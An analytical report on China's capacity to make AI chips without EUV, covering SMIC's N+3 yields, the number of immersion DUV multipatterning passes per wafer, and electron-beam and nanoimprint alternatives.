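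Wang's yield estimates fall more slowly with die size than the Poisson model predicts. Assuming his phone chip is 137 mm² and his large AI chip is 665 mm², a 46% yield for the first would imply about 2% for the second, but he estimates 25%. His figures would make sense if roughly half of all dies failed for reasons unrelated to size, such as a mistake that ruins a whole wafer, and random defects made some of the rest fail. Fitting a curve to his estimates on that assumption gives a yield for a 400 mm² die of 34% on the 7nm-class process and 23% on the 5nm-class one. Smaller dies would also help less. On the 7nm-class process, going from 665 to 400 mm² would increase the good silicon per wafer by about half, instead of doubling it.

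The evidence on yields in 2026 is mostly hearsay. A post in the forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II* lists raising N+3's yield to at least 50% as the first challenge in mass-producing the Ascend 950, which suggests that the yield was still lower. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster* reports a much higher figure, but another tipster accused the first of making it up, so the figure deserves no weight. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that the bank halved its forecast of Chinese AI chip revenue because of SMIC's yields, but this reflects the bank's belief about yields rather than a measurement.

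The number of 910Cs Huawei sold is little evidence of SMIC's yield, because Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues.

Yields should also improve with practice, and a state that ignores cost can get more practice by running more batches than sales would justify. But engineers need inspection and measurement tools to find defects, and CSIS identified a shortage of these tools as an important reason SMIC's yield had stayed low. In early 2025, SMIC obtained more equipment from Chinese factories that had stockpiled it.

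### Are AI dies too large for N+3?

TechInsights judged in March 2026 that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, citing the newness of the process and the limits of DUV as well as the size of the dies. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, had also pointed to the process's very fine wiring. But the firm's judgement was partly commercial, since it thought China might continue out of national pride even without commercial success.

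Six months earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast a surplus of Ascend dies, even with yield assumptions they called conservative. They were counting the large dies of the 910 series, which SMIC makes on older 7nm-class processes, so the two firms were looking at different processes. TechInsights acknowledged in May 2026 that some of the disagreement disappears with smaller dies like those of the 950.

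However, Patel and colleagues' claim that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month" cannot be right as written. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910 series, even if every one works. They probably meant millions a year, which is how 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* presents the estimate. An annual figure in the millions is consistent with the wafer count, since SMIC would get 3.8 million good dies a year at a 20% yield and 7.7 million at 40%.

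The same 3DTested article attributes another inconsistent estimate to SemiAnalysis. In that estimate, Huawei gets more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026 from half of SMIC's output, with a yield below 50%. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Half of that for three months is 90,000 wafers, or 7.2 million dies, so a yield below 50% would give fewer than 3.6 million working dies.

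Also, 20,000 wafers a month may not be a modest share of SMIC's capacity. It is 44% of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues expected by the end of 2025, and more than all of China's advanced output in early 2026, according to the Nikkei report cited by TrendForce.

Even so, a pessimistic forecast allows for a large domestic supply. Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027. If all of them carried Ascend 950 dies and 80% of packages survived assembly, a 35% die yield would give about 2.2 million H100e a year, and the 23% yield derived from Wang's 5nm-class estimates would give about 1.5 million. Either would exceed the million-H100e target, provided Huawei could get memory for the packages. Huawei could not match Nvidia's 2026 output from these wafers even at perfect yield, because it would need about three times as many dies as fit on them.

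## Patterning with immersion DUV: how many exposures each wafer needs

Poor yield forces SMIC to start more wafers, and with multipatterning, each wafer goes through an immersion scanner many more times. Published counts for individual layers suggest about 37 to 57 immersion passes per wafer for a 7nm-class process, and about 44 to 67 for a 5nm-class process without EUV. The ranges are wide because foundries don't publish their mask lists and chip designers can avoid some exposures by accepting stricter layout rules.

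### Printing lines finer than one exposure allows

Pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. The theoretical minimum for a single immersion exposure is about 71 nm, but a factory needs some margin above that. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* puts the working limit at 80 nm. The same publication's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* gives 38 nm as the minimum for double patterning, which implies 76 nm for one exposure. ASML's Michael Lercel says in that article that 38 nm is possible only for plain parallel lines.

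The simplest way past the limit is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, then coat it with fresh resist and repeat the process for the lines in between. This is called litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Two exposures at an 80 nm pitch produce lines at a 40 nm pitch, and a third or fourth exposure can add more. The drawback is that the gap between neighbouring lines depends on how accurately the second exposure is aligned with the first.

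Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem by using only one exposure for the lines. The scanner prints a row of temporary lines, called cores. A deposition machine then covers them with a thin, even film, and an etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each core, where it forms thin walls called spacers. Another etch removes the cores and leaves two spacers for each one, so the pitch is half what the scanner printed. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle with the first spacers as the new cores, which divides the original pitch by four. SAQP can in principle reduce a 76 nm pitch to 19 nm.

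Spacers form long unbroken lines, but a circuit needs short wires that start and stop in particular places, so factories use further exposures to make the breaks. A cut mask opens small windows through which an etch removes part of a line, and a block mask protects a spot so that no wire forms there. Breaks that are too close together can't share a mask, for the same reason that lines can't. An SAQP layer can therefore need one exposure for the cores and up to four more for the cuts and blocks, according to chentfred in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*.

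A fab can avoid some of these exposures. If alternate lines are made of different materials, an etch can remove one line and leave its neighbour intact, so the windows can be larger and breaks that would have needed separate masks can share one. A hybrid called SALELE prints the lines in two exposures but puts a spacer around the first set to keep the second at a fixed distance. It needs one more exposure than SADP to make the lines, but it can make wide breaks without a cut mask.

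### How small errors add up

Suppose a factory prints a layer by LELE and aligns both exposures to the same layer below. If each exposure has an independent error of 1.6 nm, the overlay of the better scanner that China may still buy, the error between the two sets of lines is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are 21.5 to 24 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, which leaves gaps of only about 10 nm. An error of 2.3 nm would take up almost a quarter of a gap. Errors on real wafers can be larger. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node* gives 2.5 nm for product wafers that pass through both an EUV machine and a newer immersion model.

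Misalignment also affects the connections between layers. ASML's Bart Paarhuis told Raaijmakers that features that don't line up touch over a smaller area, which raises the resistance and makes the chip slower and less energy-efficient.

SAQP has a different weakness. Suppose the cores have width w and pitch P, and the two rounds of spacers have thicknesses s₁ and s₂. The distances between neighbouring lines then take three values:

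s₁ + s₂,  w − s₂,  and  P − w − 2s₁ − s₂

Each repeat of the pattern, of length P, contains four center-to-center distances between neighboring wires, and all four should equal P/4. For N+3's finest wires, P is 130 nm, so the target is 32.5 nm. If the first spacer is 1 nm too thick, two of the distances grow to 33.5 nm and another shrinks to 30.5 nm. This error, called pitch walking, comes from deposition and etching, so a better scanner would do little to prevent it.

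Printed lines also have slightly ragged edges, and because a spacer follows the edge of its core, the raggedness carries over into the wires. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If line width and roughness each contribute an illustrative 1 nm, the total error rises from the 2.3 nm due to overlay to 2.7 nm. Overlay still dominates the total, but a chip has billions of features, and a few unusually large errors can ruin a die.

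### What the teardown of N+3 found

The best public evidence on SMIC's patterning is the June 2026 teardown by Ahmad and Wagner. They cut thin slices in two perpendicular directions through the processor cores and cache memory of Huawei's Kirin 9030 and measured them under an electron microscope. They did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. In the table, M0 is the lowest layer of wires, just above the transistors, and higher-numbered layers are further up.

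| Layer | Pitch in N+3 | Pitch in TSMC N6 | Likely patterning in N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (the raised channels of the transistors) | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | SAQP |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | SAQP |
| M1 | 38 nm | 57 nm | SADP |
| M2 | 40 nm | 40 nm | SADP |
| M3 | 44 nm | 40 nm | Double patterning |
| M4–M6 | 80–82 nm | Varies with the design | Single exposure |

The patterning methods are inferences from the pitches and shapes. Making M0 by SADP would require cores 65 nm apart, which is too close for one immersion exposure to print. Quadruple patterning requires cores 130 nm apart, which one exposure can print. For M1 and M2, SADP requires cores 76 and 80 nm apart, right at the practical limit of a single exposure. The fins were harder to work out because their spacing is irregular in the processor cores. Comparing them with the fins in the memory showed that both fit a single 32 nm grid,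 which is consistent with quadruple patterning from cores 128 nm apart.

N+3 has a calculated density of 113.4 million transistors per mm², compared with 107.7 million for N6. Both figures are based on a standard mix of two small circuits, not on transistor counts from either chip. Both processes have a 57 nm gate pitch, and the whole difference comes from the standard cells, the building blocks of the layout, which are 228 nm tall in N+3 and 240 nm tall in N6. SMIC reduced the cell height partly by placing the gate contact directly over the transistor instead of beside it.

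Ahmad and Wagner measured features a few nanometres wide in only a handful of slices, and they treat the absolute sizes as approximate. They could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in the images but could not identify the wavelength used, so they could not tell which layers of the N6 chip TSMC had printed with EUV. The images do show a drawback of SAQP, because the trenches for the M0 wires narrow more towards the bottom than those for M1 and M2.

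Six months earlier, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had classified N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The two findings are consistent, because N6 is itself an improved 7nm process. By Ahmad and Wagner's measure, N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5nm. The firms differ slightly on the gate pitch. TechInsights saw little improvement, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, while Ahmad and Wagner found that the pitch had shrunk by 9.5% since N+2.

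### Immersion passes per wafer

TechInsights has since reconstructed N+3's complete mask set in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. It sells that analysis to subscribers, so an estimate from public sources has to combine partial counts.

The wiring layers are the best documented. A translated analysis on SemiWiki, based on images of opened chips, gives four exposures each for M0 and M1 in N+2 and three each for M2 and M3, or 14 in total. For N+3 it gives 14 or 15, depending on whether M0 needs three or four cut masks. Its description of how some layers are patterned differs from Ahmad and Wagner's; for example, it lists SALELE for M2.

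*The Environmental effect of IC Chip Manufacturing* (Firrincieli, 2023), from the Belgian research centre imec, gives a slightly lower count. In its model 7nm process, EUV prints M0 and V0 (the layer of vias, or vertical connections, between M0 and M1) with one mask each, a third as many as immersion needs. Immersion must therefore need six masks for the two layers. Three of them are for V0, which leaves three for M0.

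The estimates in the other rows of the table below rely more on assumptions. The estimate for fins is one exposure for the cores and two to four for cuts. For gates, it is one for the cores and one or two for cuts. The estimate for V0 is three or four exposures, because the SemiWiki analysis suggests that N+3 may need one more than N+2. By analogy with V0, the estimate is also three or four for each of the two layers of contacts, which join the transistors to the wires. For the next two via layers after V0, it is two or three each.

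Higher up, the wires are far enough apart for single exposures. In the low case, only M4 to M6 and the vias below them use immersion scanners, which takes six passes. The high case also includes M7 to M11, although older scanners without the water film could probably print those.

The 5nm-class columns describe N+4, which Ahmad and Wagner project as the successor to N+3. M2 moves to SAQP, and M1 either does the same or has a much looser pitch. The estimate also assumes one more exposure for the gates and one more for each layer of contacts and lower vias.

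| Layers | 7nm-class, low | 7nm-class, high | 5nm-class, low | 5nm-class, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gates | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Contacts | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Wires, M0–M3 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| Vias, V0–V2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Upper wires and vias | 6 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| **Immersion passes** | **37** | **57** | **44** | **67** |

ASML's own count is a check on the 7nm-class columns. The company told Semiconductor Engineering that a 7nm process takes 34 lithography steps with immersion and nine with EUV. A complete chip has many more than nine layers, so the comparison must cover only the finest ones. Without the upper wires and vias, the table gives 31 to 41. ASML sells EUV machines, so it had a reason to choose a comparison that makes immersion look bad, but its figure is near the low end of the table's range.

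The table's 5nm-class counts can be checked against figures from TSMC, which started using EUV on many layers at that generation. At a 2019 conference, TSMC reported using EUV for more than ten layers. According to its paper, each one replaced at least four immersion layers, but the presenter said three. Scotten Jones, who models chip costs, estimated in a SemiWiki report on the conference that TSMC would use about 15 EUV masks. At those ratios, they would replace 45 to 60 immersion exposures. The investor blog siliconmatter, in *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*, gives only 30 to 45. The table has 35 to 46 for the same kinds of layers (everything except the fins and the upper wires and vias). If 60 were right, the table's high case would rise to about 81 passes.

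However, N+4 should need fewer exposures than an immersion version of TSMC's 5nm process, because its wires would be further apart. Its M2 pitch would be about 35 nm, compared with 28 nm for TSMC's finest wires. *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV* (Draper, 2020) describes how one EUV mask replaced five immersion masks on a metal layer and printed a cleaner pattern. According to the SemiWiki analysis of N+3, the immersion pattern was worse because very small cut windows print as ellipses or circles instead of rectangles, so they can leave horns on the ends of the wires or cut them at an angle.

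Layout rules could reduce the number of exposures. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, by chentfred, describes a patent of the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier. With SAQP and selective etching, it reports, a metal layer at a 28 nm pitch needs only three masks if every break in the lines falls on a diagonal grid. According to the SemiWiki analysis, four masks are more realistic unless customers accept restrictions on their designs. A foundry with hundreds of customers would struggle to impose them, but SMIC makes its most advanced chips mainly for Huawei, and the state could tell other designers to comply.

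Older scanners expose the remaining layers, including most of those for implanting ions. Jones put TSMC's immersion-only 7nm process at 78 masks. If 37 to 57 of these are immersion passes, 21 to 41 are left for other machines. Jones's total for TSMC's 5nm process was 70 masks, and replacing its 15 EUV masks with three or four immersion masks each would raise that to between 100 and 115. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, similarly read TSMC's chart as implying more than 100 masks without EUV. The total therefore rises by about half, even though exposures triple or quadruple on the layers that need EUV.

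These extra passes raise the wafer's cost less than proportionally, because an immersion exposure is much cheaper than an EUV one. According to an article on extending DUV, also on SemiWiki, two rounds of immersion lithography and etching cost much less than one EUV exposure. The total scanner time is still large. The 99,000 wafers needed for a million H100e a year (at a 35% die yield and 80% packaging survival) would need 3.7 to 5.6 million immersion passes.

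Patterning with immersion DUV also requires more processing on the factory's other machines. In imec's model, switching M0 and V0 to EUV cuts the number of process steps by a factor of 2.4. Direct emissions from making the lower wiring fall by 71%, which Firrincieli attributes to less etching and deposition.

### N+4 and N+5

SMIC has not announced N+4 or N+5. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what they might look like from the options that N+3 leaves open.

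For N+4, SMIC could reduce the cell height from 228 to 198 nm by cutting the number of M0 wires in each standard cell from five to four and putting the two types of transistor closer together. The gate pitch could shrink from 57 to 54 nm, which Intel reached without EUV. The M2 pitch would then have to shrink to about 35 nm, which requires SAQP. M1 would also need SAQP at a 36 nm pitch, unless SMIC relaxed it to 54 nm and accepted fewer routes for signals. The result would be 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's 5nm.

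N+5 would need a larger change: backside contacts, which connect the power wires to the transistors from the back of the wafer. This frees space on the front, so the cell height could fall to 170 nm even with M0 relaxed slightly to about 34 nm. With a 53 nm gate pitch, this gives 163.6 million transistors per mm². But SMIC would have to thin the wafer enough to reach the transistors from behind, align patterns on the back to features on the front, and build a second set of wiring on the back. The table does not include the exposures that the backside layers would need.

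Both densities are simply N+3's density scaled up for the smaller cell height and gate pitch, so they don't show whether SMIC can make the cells at a useful yield. Projections from assumed dimensions can also be far off. In 2019 Jones used the same measure to forecast about 185 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's 5nm process, a third more than Ahmad and Wagner now estimate.

SMIC is at least exploring finer patterns. In a patent application first filed in October 2024, it targets a 24 nm pitch, using SAQP in some areas of a chip and LELE in others, with no more than five masks for the layer. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, considered 5nm and even 3nm chips theoretically possible without EUV, though with many cut masks, tight design restrictions and high costs.

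Ahmad and Wagner judge each step towards N+4 plausible by itself but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. One reason is that the changes depend on each other. A shorter cell means M2 needs SAQP, which adds cut masks to a layer that carries signals between cells. The shorter cell also leaves less room for the contacts underneath. Another reason is that losses compound with each pass. If every pass on the fine layers ruined 1% of the dies, the 31 to 41 passes of the 7nm class would leave 66–73% of them, and the 38 to 51 passes of the 5nm class would leave 60–68%. Each pass would probably also ruin a larger share of dies in the 5nm class, because the same error takes up more of a smaller gap.

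Better scanners would solve only part of this. The SemiWiki analysis of N+3 notes that TSMC and Intel made fins and gates nearly as small with older immersion scanners, and suggests that SMIC's yield problems come largely from difficulty controlling the spacers and etches in SAQP. It projects that an immersion version of N+4 will enter production in 2027 or 2028, with products a year later.

N+4 might not help a state whose main shortage is scanner time. By the estimates above, it would fit 22% more transistors on a wafer than N+3 but need 18–19% more immersion passes, so each pass would produce only 2–3% more transistors. A small drop in yield would cancel that gain. N+4 would still make individual chips faster or more efficient, and each package could hold more computing power, which would matter if memory or packaging limited production more than scanner time does.

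Huawei also plans to raise density by stacking logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its roadmap reaches 215 million transistors per mm² of package area by 2030 and 295 million in 2031. Stacking does not reduce the number of exposures, because every die in the stack still needs the full set of passes.

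## Electron beams, nanoimprint and other slow tools: how many machines it would take

SMIC needs several immersion passes for each of its finest layers, while electron beams and nanoimprint stamps can make finer patterns in one step. Chipmakers have mostly avoided them for volume production, but a state that ignores cost could accept very slow machines and buy more of them. With electron beams, it might need from about a hundred to tens of thousands of machines. With nanoimprint, it would need only about ten, but more machines would not solve nanoimprint's main problems.

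### Writing with electrons

An electron-beam machine can work without a mask. It moves a narrow beam across the resist and switches it on and off, and the electrons change the resist where they land. As de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, points out, resolution has never been the limit of this method, but speed has. The time depends on how much electric charge the resist needs:

time per layer = dose × written area / beam current

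The dose is the charge needed per square centimetre, in microcoulombs (µC). A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the dose is 30 µC/cm² and the pattern covers half the wafer, the beam must deliver about 10,600 µC. At a current of 1 microampere (µA), which is 1 µC per second, that takes about 3 hours. ASML's flagship immersion scanners can expose 330 wafers in one hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

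N+3 has about eleven layers that need several immersion passes each. If electron beams wrote ten of them in a factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the higher estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025, the factory would have to write 500,000 layers a month. A machine that runs 80% of the time has 584 working hours a month, enough for 198 layers, so the factory would need about 2,500 machines. The writing would hardly delay each wafer, because ten layers take 30 hours and a wafer already spends about three months in the factory.

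The real number could be much higher. *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013) describes a machine with a beam current of 1 µA, made by IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian maker of mask-writing tools. The machine splits one broad beam into 262,144 small ones and sweeps them all across the surface. Where the pattern is blank, it deflects the beams into a plate that stops them. A half-filled pattern therefore takes as long as a full one, and the 3 hours become 6.

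A dose of 30 µC/cm² may also be too low, because electrons land at random. At that dose, a 20 nm square receives about 750 electrons, with a typical variation of 27, or 3.7%. At 100 µC/cm² it receives about 2,500, and the variation falls to 2%. IMS planned to use the higher dose for advanced masks because it makes the edges of lines smoother. But sweeping a whole wafer with 1 µA at the higher dose takes almost 20 hours, and the factory needs about 17,000 machines.

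Even this estimate counts only the time a machine spends exposing resist. IMS expected its machine to take about 10 hours per mask at 100 µC/cm². A wafer has about five times the patterned area of a mask, so one layer of a wafer would take about 51 hours at the same speed, and the factory would need 44,000 machines. When Semiconductor Engineering published *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*, IMS had only 50 multi-beam machines in the field.

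To write wafers faster, engineers have to add more columns, the tubes that focus the beams, because electrons repel each other and too much current in one beam blurs it. Platzgummer and colleagues calculated that writing 100 wafers an hour would take more than 2,000 µA. That would require fitting 50 to 100 columns above a single wafer and then grouping 10 to 20 such machines. The researchers considered this technically possible but very difficult, and every project they reviewed was still trying to make one column work at 1 to 4 µA.

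### Machines built for wafers

The Dutch company MAPPER got further than most, installing a machine with 65,000 beams at CEA-Leti, a French research institute. *High throughput Maskless Lithography* (Stegemann, 2018) reports that the machine was close to covering a 300 mm wafer in an hour. MAPPER advertised more than 450 wafers a month per machine, compared with fewer than 25 for an ordinary electron-beam tool. The figure for the ordinary tool fits the formula, since the older mask writers that Platzgummer and colleagues describe deliver about 0.1 µA, enough for 20 layers a month in the example above.

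SecureFoundry, a Texas company, now has a machine that also uses 65,000 beams and seems to be based on MAPPER's. It patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SecureFoundry aims to redefine chipmaking with Hyper-Beam Array (HBA) Lithography System*. A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area, so it would take 2.25 hours at the same speed.

The table gives the number of machines needed to write ten layers per wafer. The last two columns assume that 35% of dies and 80% of packages work, as in the earlier estimate of 99,000 wafers for a million H100e.

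| Machine | Layers a month | Machines for 50,000 wafers a month | Machines for a million H100e a year | Machines for DeepSeek's cluster in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS mask writer, adapted to wafers | 11 | 44,000 | 7,300 | 580 |
| Single beam, 0.1 µA | 20 | 25,000 | 4,200 | 330 |
| Worked example, 1 µA | 198 | 2,500 | 420 | 33 |
| SecureFoundry | 260 | 1,900 | 320 | 25 |
| MAPPER, 65,000 beams | 450 | 1,100 | 180 | 15 |
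| MAPPER, planned version with over a million beams | 5,000 | 100 | 17 | 2 |

The machines fast enough for a few dozen to supply DeepSeek's cluster print patterns that are too coarse. The finest lines in MAPPER's 2018 results were 80 nm apart, which immersion DUV can print in one exposure, while N+3's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. SecureFoundry optimised its machine for the 22nm to 65nm generations. MAPPER's machine at CEA-Leti also aligned layers poorly, with an overlay error of about 15 nm, almost half the distance between N+3's finest wires.

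China's best-known electron-beam machine, Zhejiang University's Xizhi, can write lines 8 nm wide with an accuracy of 0.6 nm, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025), which describes it as a tool for quantum-chip research. But it draws point by point, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* describes it as unsuited to making AI chips in volume. If it is as slow as the ordinary tools in MAPPER's comparison, a factory starting 50,000 wafers a month would need more than 20,000 of them.

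Electron beams could write only the cuts, after immersion scanners and spacers have made the long parallel lines. One electron-beam pass would replace the three or four cut masks that a layer such as M0 needs. Platzgummer and colleagues cite an argument by the Californian company Multibeam that cuts cover only about 5% of a wafer. Writing 5% at 1 µA and 30 µC/cm² takes 18 minutes, so ten layers at 50,000 wafers a month would need about 250 machines, or 840 at the higher dose. This saves time only if the machine can send its beams straight to the cuts, which IMS's sweeping design can't do.

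Multibeam's latest machine has up to 18 columns with one beam each. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that it produces ten times as much as a single-beam tool and prints features down to about 30 nm. The company intends it for packaging, photonics and other specialised work, not leading-edge processors.

### Stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp, called a template, into liquid resist. Canon of Japan sells the most advanced machine, which Koch and Patel (2025) describe in *Nanoimprint Lithography*. An inkjet printer puts droplets of resist on one 26 × 33 mm field of the wafer. The machine bends the template by about 10 micrometres so that its centre touches first, then lowers the rest, which pushes excess resist outwards. Once the resist has filled the pattern, the machine aligns the template a final time and hardens the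 resist with a flash of ultraviolet light. It then lifts the template and moves to the next field.

Each field takes about 1.3 seconds, so one station can process up to 25 wafers an hour, and Canon markets the stations in sets of four. At 80% availability, nine sets could print the worked example's 500,000 layers a month, which would take 2,500 electron-beam machines. *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, 2018) reports that a four-station Canon machine reached 90 wafers an hour. At that speed, the factory would need ten sets.

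The templates are the weak point. Unlike a photomask, a template has to carry the pattern at its final size, and it touches every field. Koch and Patel report that a template lasts about 50 wafers, while a photomask lasts well over 100,000. Canon claims a template life more than ten times the 50-wafer figure. Hamaya and colleagues reported up to 125 lots, or about 3,100 wafers at the usual 25 per lot, but they used a test pattern of contact holes. The 50-wafer figure comes from customers trying the machine. They would benefit from a cheap alternative to EUV, so they have no obvious reason to understate how long templates last.

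If each template lasts for 50 wafers, one in constant use wears out in two hours, and the factory would go through 10,000 a month. A state could pay for that many, because an electron beam has to write only the master template. The factory imprints copies of the master and uses those copies to make the working templates. Inspecting them all would be harder, because checking a template takes about as long as it lasts. Each imprint station would need its own inspection machine, so nine sets would need 36. Koch and Patel estimate that equipping one modern factory this way would take roughly a year's worldwide output of mask inspection tools. SMIC was short of inspection equipment even without nanoimprint.

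If the factory skips inspection, it risks printing the same defect in every field. A field can hold two 400 mm² AI dies or six phone processors of 137 mm². One fatal defect on the template ruins half the AI dies but only a sixth of the phone chips, unless it falls in a core that the designer can switch off. Wear adds defects, because a piece that breaks off the template leaves a flaw in the pattern and becomes a loose particle.

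Imprinting also adds random defects. Canon's pilot machine of 2015–16 had about one defect per cm², according to Patsnap, a patent-data company. If every defect were fatal, fewer than 2% of 400 mm² AI dies would survive a single layer. For half the dies to survive ten imprinted layers, each layer could add only about 0.017 fatal defects per cm², almost 60 times fewer. Phone chips could tolerate three times as many defects per cm².

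Canon has probably improved on its pilot machine, but Koch and Patel found that in recent conference presentations, the memory makers Kioxia and Micron were still complaining about defects. These customers also suggested that features below 20 nm would need double patterning, because the master templates are too rough. Two Canon engineers interviewed in the company's *Nanoimprint Lithography* say that customers are making final adjustments for mass production, and that Canon still has to extend mask life and reduce costs.

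Alignment is a further limit. Canon specifies an overlay of 4 nm or better, which Koch and Patel consider about four times too large. Hamaya and colleagues got about 2 nm when one machine printed both layers, but 3.4 nm when they combined nanoimprint with another machine's layer. A factory that used nanoimprint for only ten layers would often have to combine machines in this way. The error arises partly because Canon's machine reads alignment marks only at the corners of each field, while ASML's scanners read about ten times as many across the wafer. Koch and Patel think Canon can fix this, though it may have to redesign much of the machine.

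China might be able to get a Canon machine. American rules restrict it, but Koch and Patel point out that Japan's controls don't prohibit re-export, and they think SMIC or a company linked to Huawei might find it worth trying.

China's own nanoimprint maker, Prinano, is further behind. In August 2025 it announced its first delivery of a machine that stamps one field at a time. The customer works on specialty processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs*. The machine's resolution reportedly matches Canon's, but its overlay and throughput are unclear, according to van Gerven (2025), *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*.

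In June 2026 Prinano claimed to have validated mass production of photonic chips, which use light instead of electrical signals, with a different machine that presses a whole 200 mm wafer at once. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) gives the machine's line width as below 10 nm, but its alignment error only as below 100 nm. An error of 100 nm would shift a layer by three of N+3's finest wires. Photonic chips can often tolerate this because they have fewer layers to align, and Prinano does not intend to make AI processors.

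### What extra machines can fix

A state can compensate for slow but accurate machines by buying more of them. It can also run machines more slowly to improve quality, especially with electron beams. A higher dose reduces random variation, and overlapping sweeps average out faults. IMS's machine can cover each spot up to 16 times, so it can tolerate up to 100 faulty beams if they are scattered.

More machines can make up for defects only if a fair share of dies survives. If 80% of dies survive each of ten nanoimprint layers, 11% survive all ten, and the factory needs about nine times as many wafers. If only half survive each layer, it needs about a thousand times as many. Those extra wafers also have to go through the immersion scanners for their other layers, so defects from a cheap nanoimprint machine would use up time on scanners that China can't easily replace.

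Adding machines does not reduce misalignment. If one machine places a via 15 nm from its wire, identical machines will too. Slow writing can make alignment harder because the wafer has more time to change temperature. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so warming a 300 mm wafer by a hundredth of a degree stretches it by about 8 nm. The machine can correct for this by measuring alignment marks on the wafer as it writes. MAPPER's machine aligned each column of fields separately, but its alignment was still far less accurate than N+3 requires.

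### X-rays, self-assembly and atom beams

Other alternatives are too immature to estimate how many machines they would need. Substrate, an American start-up, wants to print with X-rays from a particle accelerator built into the lithography machine. It has published images of contacts that it compares to those of 2nm- and 3nm-class processes, but few technical details and no timeline, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. Tom's Hardware found an image of vias 30 nm apart impressive, assuming it was a real laboratory result and not a simulation. Even if the image is real, it shows only that the method can print a small area well. A factory also needs good alignment, few defects across whole wafers and consistent results for months.

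Directed self-assembly uses polymers that separate by themselves into fine stripes or dots, guided by a coarser pattern. It still needs lithography to make the guiding pattern and usually to cut the stripes, and the polymers sometimes settle in the wrong arrangement. Atom-beam lithography uses neutral atoms instead of electrons, which avoids the repulsion that blurs a crowded electron beam, but it is still a laboratory method.

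### Uses for a slow machine

Electron beams are already essential in chip factories for writing masks. IMS's latest mask writer has 590,000 beams, and *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) lists Intel, Samsung and TSMC among the manufacturers that depend on such machines. Even if every mask took 10 hours, one machine could write the 78 masks of an immersion-only 7nm process in about 40 days. The factory could use each mask for tens of thousands of wafers, so a few mask writers could support a large AI chip programme.

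Writing directly on the wafer makes sense when a customer wants too few chips to justify a set of masks. It lets engineers test several versions of a design on one wafer, and it lets a military replace obsolete parts. MAPPER's proposed uses included spare chips for defence equipment more than 20 years old, and SecureFoundry began by making specialised chips for the US military, according to Dallas Innovates. A machine that writes 450 layers a month could pattern ten layers on each of 45 wafers. At 100 mm² per die, that is about 29,000 dies a month before losses, which could be plenty for a weapons programme that can use older, coarser processes.

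Making a small supply of AI chips for secure government work is a less convincing use for electron beams. Making 10,000 Ascend 950s a year takes about 500 wafers at the yields assumed above. Writing ten layers on each wafer would take 37 of IMS's mask writers, even if engineers could adapt them to wafers and align them well enough. SMIC can start 500 wafers in less than a day at 20,000 a month, so a state would have little reason to make AI chips with electron beams while its immersion scanners still worked.

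## Counting the immersion scanners China has, can keep running and can build

China had received about 343 immersion scanners by early 2026, and making a million H100e a year would take fewer than ten of them. If China used many of them only for AI chips, it might even have enough scanner time to match Nvidia's output. Its larger risk is losing the parts and engineers that keep the scanners working, because ASML and its suppliers provide many of these.

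### From scanners to wafers

A scanner that runs 80% of the time at 200 passes an hour completes 1.4 million passes a year. If each wafer needs 40 passes, that is enough for 35,000 wafers a year, or about 2,900 a month.

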